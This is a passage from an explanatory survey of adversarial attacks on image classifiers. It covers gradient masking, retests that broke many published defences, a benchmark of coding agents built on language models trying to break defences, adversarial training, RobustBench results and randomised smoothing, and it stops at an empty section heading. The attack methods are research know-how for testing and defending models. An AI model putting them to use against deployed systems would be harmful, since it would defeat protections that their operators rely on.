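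Suppose the invented classifier first rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Every pixel in the grey cat picture is 0.5, and a tiny change to any of them rounds back to 0.5, so the scores don't change and every slope is zero. But rounding leaves each pixel close to its original value, so the attacker computes the slopes as if there were no rounding. As before, the attacker finds that darkening the first pixel and brightening the second moves the picture toward "dog". With steps of 0.02, the scores stay the same for the first six steps. At the seventh, the pixels reach 0.36 and 0.64, which round to 0.25 and 0.75. The "cat" score drops to 0.5, the "dog" score rises to 3.5 and the label flips. Without the rounding, it would have flipped one step earlier.

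In symbols, if $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ is the rest of the classifier, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attack must keep the real rounding in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

One defence they broke this way, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. That figure came from a white-box attack, and a black-box attack in the same tests had lowered the accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass and cut the accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training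 without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding reduced robustness because it weakened the attack used in training, so the network was never trained against strong attacks.

### Nine defences from one conference

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks, but gave no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's inventors had set. For most, the limit was a max-norm change of 0.031, or about 8 brightness steps. The table shows four defences whose inventors reported a robust accuracy.

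| Defence | Data | Robust accuracy reported | After the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding pictures from clean patches, and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The inventors of random resizing had called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with expectation over transformation, the averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle. Against the two ImageNet defences, they picked a random target label for each picture and made the classifier output it every time.

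Defense-GAN was partly broken, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that didn't rely on gradient masking trained the classifier on pictures altered by attacks, and the claims made for them held up.

### Thirteen defences that had tried adaptive attacks

In response to these results, more researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether this had helped. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover a wide range of ideas, each under the budget for which its inventors had claimed protection. They got around all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended model.

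The retests needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask its gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by a tenth of a percent can alter which outputs survive, so the loss stays flat over a tiny range and then jumps, and the slope at one point gives no information about the loss after the jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging slopes over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, their attack reduced robust accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the defence alone, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the defence with adversarial training.

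Another defence added random noise to each picture and rejected it if the scores shifted too much. Ordinary attacks tend to produce pictures that are either unusually close to the boundary between labels, where noise changes the answer, or labelled with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a normal picture of another class and altered the attacked picture until its scores matched those of the normal one. The defence's inventors had reported that the test caught 71.4% of attacks when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range. After the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none, while still rejecting some unaltered pictures.

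Other defences failed for more ordinary reasons. One network applied an exponential and then a logarithm to its scores. This has no mathematical effect, but it made the slopes numerically unstable, and removing the step was enough to break the defence. A second network gave different answers to the same unaltered picture, with a 5% to 10% chance of a wrong one, so an attacker could get a wrong answer by submitting the picture repeatedly.

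Tramèr and colleagues tried only to make the classifiers give any wrong label, so their results refute the claims of robustness but don't show that an attacker could get any label they chose. They also say that some of the ideas behind the defences might still add protection, but that nobody had yet tested them well enough to know.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and stacks them into one input. It then combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule called CrossMax, which prevents any single layer from deciding the answer. They reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels.

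The defence had better evidence than many earlier ones. It had been tested against AutoAttack, a standard set of automatic attacks. When the researchers altered a blank picture until the network labelled it "cat", cat-like features appeared, as they often do with truly robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code. They couldn't test the strongest versions because neither the models nor their training code was public, so they started from 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rather than 72%. The table shows how robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 fell with each improvement to the attack.

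| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the perturbation. The altered pictures still fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had been hiding the gradients that the attack needed. Combining the best attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6% on the two datasets. Each figure is based on 100 test pictures, so the margin of error is about six or seven points, far too small to explain the gap from the original claim.

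A simple check would have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every picture had a misclassified neighbour within the amount of change the attack was allowed. A sound attack should always find that neighbour, but the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' first attempt was also wrong. Each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, which allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and using a separate program to check the size of the changes.

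### Whether AI agents can do the retesting

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, have since made this an open question. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of 51 published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agents had to alter 1,000 pictures within the usual limit on how much each could change, and an attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

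The best agent on the published defences, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. The best agent on the exercises, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24. Most failures came early. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients from 22 of them. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a multi-step attack on 11. When a defence hid its gradients, the agent never correctly repaired them.

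Old software caused some of the agents' failures. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. These failures are poor evidence of how strong the defences are.

The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence and used models from early 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 21% is a poor estimate of what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help have devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 earlier methods, though this doesn't measure how well agents break published image defences.

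### Judging a new defence by the record

The studies from 2017, 2018 and 2020 together covered 32 defences. Attackers got around 30 at least in part, and the two exceptions both used adversarial training. These results carry more weight because the attackers did not pick only weak-looking targets. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven detection papers to appear. Athalye and colleagues took the defences at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected.

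The rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of success by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 30 failures in 30 attempts, it gives the next defence a $1/32$ chance of surviving, or about 3%. The true chance may be higher or lower, because the defences weren't independent attempts. Many shared the same flaw, and a new defence that avoids it should have a better chance.

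These failures don't prove that no defence will ever work. Each retest refutes a claim about one design at one attack budget, and a later version may fix the flaw. Zhang and colleagues point out that adversarial training revived an idea that researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed. Some broken defences also still made attacks harder, as dropout did on CIFAR-10. But many defences have failed when retested, so it makes sense to ask for much stronger evidence for a new one than its inventors' own tests.

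### Oscillatory predictive learning

One example is oscillatory predictive learning, a defence from September 2026. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report that it has a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255. The method needs much less computation than the usual approaches because it never trains on attacked pictures and doesn't clean pictures before classifying them.

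The network's units are oscillators, which can be pictured as points moving around a circle. Over several rounds, neighbouring oscillators pull one another towards agreement. If a perturbation disturbs a few of them, the others are meant to pull them back. Before learning any labels, the network also learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. The oscillators alone reached 64.98%, and the prediction training raised this to 76.63%. The same training gave an ordinary ResNet almost no protection.

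Habibi and colleagues checked for gradient masking with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, a black-box attack, attacks computed on another network, and longer searches. Even so, their design starts its oscillators in random positions and runs nine rounds of updates, and both features have hidden gradients in other defences.

Some of their checks were also weaker than those that broke "Ensemble everything everywhere". Their AutoAttack runs averaged each slope over 20 random draws and their separate gradient attack over 5, while Zhang and colleagues used up to 100. The transferred pictures came from a ResNet-50, whose design is very different from the target's. Tramèr and colleagues found that transfer attacks need a substitute very similar to the target, and that even the best usually succeed less than half the time.

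The comparison with other defences doesn't settle the matter either. Habibi and colleagues list a score of 71.29% under the same test for DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. But *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues in which defences of this type collapsed once the attackers computed the slopes correctly.

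Describing each oscillator with four numbers instead of two made the network more accurate on ordinary pictures but much easier to attack. An outside attacker might therefore start by computing perturbations on the four-number version, or on one with fixed starting positions, and trying them on the original, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed CrossMax. If the robust accuracy stayed near 76% after several outside teams had tried attacks like these, it would be a major result.

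## Adversarially trained image classifiers

The only two defences that held up fully in the retests of 2017, 2018 and 2020 used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on pictures that an attack has just altered to fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step version in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues strengthened it in 2017 with projected gradient descent. Adversarial training remains the standard way to harden an image classifier.

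### A minimisation around a maximisation

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to each picture:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

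The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, with the weights held fixed. The minimisation outside is the trainer's.

In the invented three-label classifier, the grey cat picture has a loss of 0.17, so ordinary training would have little left to improve on it. An attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.12 can do the most damage by darkening the first and third pixels by 0.12 and brightening the other two by the same amount. The scores become 0.6 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0 for "airplane", so the label changes to "dog" and the loss rises to 1.11. Adversarial training uses this altered picture to update the weights. One update, with an invented learning rate of 1, cuts the worst-case loss to 0.51, and the label is "cat" again.

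With a single picture, most of that improvement comes from raising the "cat" score for every input. Training pictures of dogs and airplanes push that score down, so over many pictures the classifier has to rely less on the patterns that an attacker can change.

### What one training step costs

The worst perturbation is easy to find in the invented classifier because its scores are linear formulas. In a deep network, the trainer can only search for it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of projected gradient descent of 2/255 each, starting from a random point within the budget of 8/255 around each training picture. The trainer then updates the weights using a loss called TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the clean picture with a penalty for giving different probabilities to the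 clean and attacked versions. The next training step attacks new pictures using the updated weights.

The unit of cost is a forward pass, meaning one run of the network on a picture. An ordinary training step costs about three, because the backward pass that finds the slopes for the weights costs about two. The adversarial step costs about 27:

| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
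| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass for the pixels only | 20 |
| One run on the clean picture, for the attack to compare with | 1 |
| Runs on the clean and attacked pictures for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both, for the weights | 4 |

This ninefold increase in computation kept most research on small pictures and small networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced it for ImageNet by doing most of the training with one-step attacks on pictures shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, followed by a short stage with three-step attacks on full-size pictures. With one vision transformer, shrinking the pictures cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%.

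### Four attacks in a row

Testing a finished model with projected gradient descent can also give misleading results. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to the method's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The paper introduces AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the previous attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

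| Attack | How it searches | Length on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Lowers the probability of the true label | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted loss | Aims at each wrong label separately | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each wrong label | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Square Attack | Tries random square-shaped changes, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

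Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far.

The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

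where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The targeted attack uses a variant of it. For the grey cat picture the loss is −2/3, because "cat" leads "dog" by 2 and "airplane" by 3. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −2/3, so the inflated scores that hid the gradients in defensive distillation have no effect on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, because an adaptive attack may lower the accuracy further.

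Weaker attacks still make new defenses look more robust than they are. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The module raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.1% to 58.7% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% against the stronger AutoAttack. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from making the simpler attack less effective.

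### What RobustBench counts

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on models other researchers have submitted. It fixes the max-norm budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes three kinds of model that tend to make attacks fail without being robust: those with zero gradients, those that use randomness, and those that run a search while classifying. The oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues would be excluded because it starts from random positions.

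A column next to each model's AutoAttack score gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack, including outside ones, has produced. The table uses that column to list the best CIFAR-10 model from each year in which the record rose.

| Year | Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
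| 2020 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The 2018 model, by Mądry and colleagues, has kept its 44% robust accuracy against the attacks invented since. RobustBench records that MALT, a 2024 attack, lowered the robust accuracy of the top model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard from 42.67% to 42.66%. By contrast, defences that relied on hidden gradients lost tens of points when stronger attacks appeared.

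### The best models in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 catalogue of RobustBench models, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best ImageNet model has 78.80% and 62.12%. Both use MeanSparse, a step added after training that flattens small variations in the network's features.

Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack alone, and the CIFAR-10 figure is too high. RobustBench lists an adaptive attack that replaces the flattening with something smoother on the backward pass, a method that broke several defences in 2018. The attack lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% for the model by Bartoldson and colleagues on which the attacked model was built. Similar attacks lowered the figures for another MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10 by 3.1 points and for one on CIFAR-100 by 2.5 points. The ImageNet figure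 may be a few points too high for the same reason.

No model on RobustBench is newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the Bartoldson model first on CIFAR-10. Papers outside the leaderboard report better results. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reach 71.0% robust accuracy, almost nine points above the best model on RobustBench, using a network with a billion weights and a billion captioned images from the web. Both results were tested with AutoAttack, but outside researchers have not attacked either model as extensively as those on the leaderboard.

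Data is the main source of these gains. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic pictures and tested it against 40 steps of projected gradient descent. With only the real CIFAR-10 training pictures, it had a robust accuracy of 56.9% and a clean accuracy of 77.2%. With nine synthetic pictures for every real one, robust accuracy rose to 73.8% and clean accuracy to 94.4%.

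### Mistakes on ordinary pictures

Adversarially trained models make more mistakes than ordinary ones when nobody is attacking them. For each of the 186 adversarially trained models in the catalogue, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of the robust model. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model and then against one with the same or a similar architecture.

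| Pictures and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models also have better architectures. It is still approximate, since for 94 models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related architecture instead. With exact matches only, the average gap is between 4.0 and 14.0 points, depending on the pictures and budget.

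However, a company choosing a model would compare it with the best available. The catalogue's top CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of clean pictures wrong, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. This is probably because adversarial training penalises the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

### Choosing the label

Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker, so it understates how hard it is to get a chosen label. Athalye and colleagues point out that defenders find it harder to show resistance to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones. This may explain why defenders rarely publish targeted success rates.

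The published figures still limit how often a targeted attack can succeed. The 2024 model labels 93.68% of clean test pictures correctly and 73.71% correctly under attack. AutoAttack therefore makes it mislabel another 19.97% of the pictures, or 21.3% of those it originally got right. A targeted attack can't succeed more often than that without also lowering the accuracy under attack. For a target chosen at random, the success rate of these attacks lies between 2.4%, if every vulnerable picture can be pushed into only one of the nine wrong labels, and 21.3%, if every one can be pushed into all nine.

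The Carlini–Wagner attack made an undefended Inception v3 output even the hardest target label for every picture, with an average change of 0.01, which is within the ImageNet budget of 4/255 (about 0.016). Under attack at this budget, the adversarially trained model by Wang and colleagues still classifies 71.0% of pictures correctly, so attacks can give a chosen wrong label to at most 29%, including pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack.

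*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) tested targeted attacks that didn't use the attacked classifier's weights, between cats and dogs and between cars and planes on CIFAR-10. The attacks altered a picture until its internal features in a separate network matched those of the target. They often worked on an ordinary classifier when the separate network was ordinary too, but they rarely worked on an adversarially trained classifier, whichever kind of network supplied the features. An attacker with the classifier's weights would presumably do better.

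### Why more computing is not enough

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. More weights shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second. The third term, $E$, stays the same however large the network and the dataset become. Better pictures lower it, from 0.56 with one of the paper's best image generators to 0.48 with a hypothetical perfect one.

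The formula implied that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to train a network less than a third as large as the earlier record holder's with the same computing budget, and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. They trained the 73.71% model with a larger budget of more than $10^{21}$ operations.

It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The computation needed grows with the product of $N$ and $D$, and the best allocation increases both at about the same rate. By a rough calculation, the network would need about ten trillion weights to sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes at that accuracy.

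The plateau is somewhat uncertain because the formula extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times more computing than the largest training run used. Over that distance, a small error in a fitted constant has a large effect. All the networks also had the same basic design, WideResNet. Wu and colleagues got their higher score with a vision transformer trained on 50 million synthetic pictures, so a better architecture could change the curve.

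### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether people could do better than the plateau. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label those pictures.

On average, the three people were right on about 64% of the pictures that the network got wrong. If they had also been right on all 7,371 that it classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the attack had made the pictures harder for them too.

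The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their label claimed. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer; for example, a picture labelled "horse" might now look like another animal. The rest were too ambiguous to label. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

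This weakens the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. The assumption fails for about 7% of the test pictures. But the other 1,902 pictures that the network got wrong still showed their labels well enough, so most of the network's failures are real. The comparison with people is also rough, because it rests on three members of the study team, who saw pictures designed to fool a network. An attacker who could search for changes that fool a particular person might lower that person's score further.

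### Robust models as a way to fool people

The invalid pictures come from a side effect of adversarial training. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that looks like faint noise. Many such patterns do not fool an adversarially trained network, so the attacker has to change something that people also use to recognise the object.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested whether small perturbations to high-resolution ImageNet pictures change what people see. The perturbations had a Euclidean norm that most work on the subject treats as barely noticeable. They did change what people saw, and did so more often when computed on a network already hardened against attack. The title of the 2023 paper calls these short paths between the categories that people perceive "wormholes".

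Elsayed and colleagues had earlier fooled people with pictures made on ordinary networks, but only when viewers had very little time to look. Pictures made on robust networks may fool people even when they have extra time. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this creates a new risk, since anyone with a robust network could use a standard attack to make pictures that mislead people.

To make an adversarially trained classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog, an attacker may have to change the picture until it looks somewhat like a dog. In the extreme case, the attacker gets the chosen output only by redrawing the cat as a dog, so the classifier's label is correct.

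### Larger budgets

Adversarial training protects less as the attacker's budget grows. The table shows results from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) for a small network design with adversarial training, tested with AutoAttack at four max-norm budgets.

| Pictures | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.5% |
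| CIFAR-100 | 23.8% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 4.1% |

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 cuts robust accuracy by more than half. At 32/255, an eighth of the full brightness range, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Some of the loss at the larger budgets must come from pictures that no longer fit their labels, since people already struggle to label some pictures at 8/255. A sticker or a repainted sign can change pixels by far more than any of these budgets allows.

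### Other norms

Training against a max-norm attack shows a model pictures in which every value changes slightly. A Euclidean budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. On an ImageNet picture, a Euclidean budget of 2 lets the attacker turn four values completely from black to white, which a max-norm budget of 4/255 forbids. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so an L1 budget of 75 allows 75 such changes.

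Some of the protection carries over to kinds of attack not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-weight model only against the max norm, but it beat the previous best max-norm-trained models by 14.2 points against Euclidean attacks with a budget of 2, and by 12.9 points against L1 attacks with a budget of 75. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes to a network's architecture, mostly in its first layers, helped even more against these attacks than against the max-norm attacks used in training.

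### Changes that no norm measures

An attacker may also rotate a picture, shift it or change its colours. According to Talluri's summary, the 2023 study MultiRobustBench tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick whichever attack worked best. In Talluri's own tests, leading models' robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower under the worst kind of attack than on average across several kinds. That figure comes from a single author testing their own software and needs independent confirmation. Both results suggest that a model's accuracy against one kind of change is a poor guide to its accuracy against an attacker who can choose among many.

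A classifier can be trained against more kinds of change, but the trainer has to know them in advance, and each one adds computation. Large visible changes are harder to defend against, and Elsayed and colleagues could still reprogram an adversarially trained Inception v3.

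## Classifiers with a proven guarantee: randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a way of classifying images. Unlike adversarial training, it comes with a proof that no change to a given image within a calculated distance can alter the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which gives a stronger guarantee than two earlier groups had proved.

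### Labelling noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. To label a picture $x$, the software adds random noise to every colour value, runs $f$ on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It returns the label that comes up most often. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

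The noise is drawn separately for each value from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a noisy 224-by-224 photograph looks like a badly tuned television picture. The noise has a Euclidean norm of about 194, while the attacks the method protects against have norms of around 1.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on pictures this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy photographs.

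### The certified radius

Suppose the base classifier gives noisy copies of $x$ the label $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. The theorem guarantees that $g$ returns $A$ for every altered picture $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. $R$ is the certified radius.

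With noise of 0.5 and a top-label probability of 0.9, the other labels share the remaining 0.1, so $p_B$ is at most 0.1 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is at most −1.28. The radius is

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

If the top-label probability rises to 0.99, the radius grows to 1.16. With a Euclidean budget of 0.64, an attacker can change one colour value by 163 brightness steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by 5 steps each. Spread over all 150,528 values of the photograph, the same budget allows less than half a step per value.

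### Why the guarantee holds

The noisy copies of a picture form a cloud of points around it. Altering the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. When this shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the original and shifted clouds overlap heavily, so a label given to most points in the original cloud must still be common in the shifted one.

The proof finds the smallest share that the label could have in the second cloud. If the base classifier returns "cat" on 90% of the first cloud, the remaining 10% does the most damage when it lies as far as possible in the direction of $\delta$, because the shifted cloud puts the most extra weight there. The worst possible base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. With that classifier, the share of "cat" after the shift is

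$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $\Phi^{-1}$. In the example, the share falls from 90% to 75% for a change of size 0.3, to 61% at 0.5, and to 50% at 0.64. Up to that point "cat" still has a majority, and every other base classifier with the same 90% does at least as well.

The argument holds for any base classifier, including a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without further information, because for any change larger than $R$, some base classifier fits the same probabilities and makes $g$ return a different label.

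A particular classifier may keep its label under slightly larger changes than the certificate guarantees. In the invented three-label classifier, noise of 0.1 leaves the grey picture labelled "cat" about 90% of the time, which gives a certified radius of 0.127. Without smoothing, the nearest picture labelled "dog" is 0.139 away, so the certificate covers most of that distance.

### Counting instead of calculating

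Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 fresh copies to count how often it appeared. They computed a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is one half or less, the software abstains, meaning it returns no label.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the bound is about 89.7% and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 900 out of 1,000, the radius is only about 0.55. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the guaranteed radius can't exceed about 3.8 times $\sigma$, because a rare disagreement is still possible.

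Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture on one graphics card from 2018. It required 100,000 forward passes per picture, while an undefended classifier needs one. Returning a label without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the software abstained on 12% of unaltered pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

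An attacker can sometimes make the software abstain with a change inside the certified radius, though not make it return a chosen answer. In the worst case for the worked example, a change of size 0.6 lowers the share of "cat" to 53%. The ideal smoothed classifier still returns "cat", but software that checks only 100 or 1,000 copies usually can't tell a 53% majority from a tie, so it abstains. An abstention may do enough harm on its own, for example when a car is approaching a sign.

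### A denoiser borrowed from an image generator

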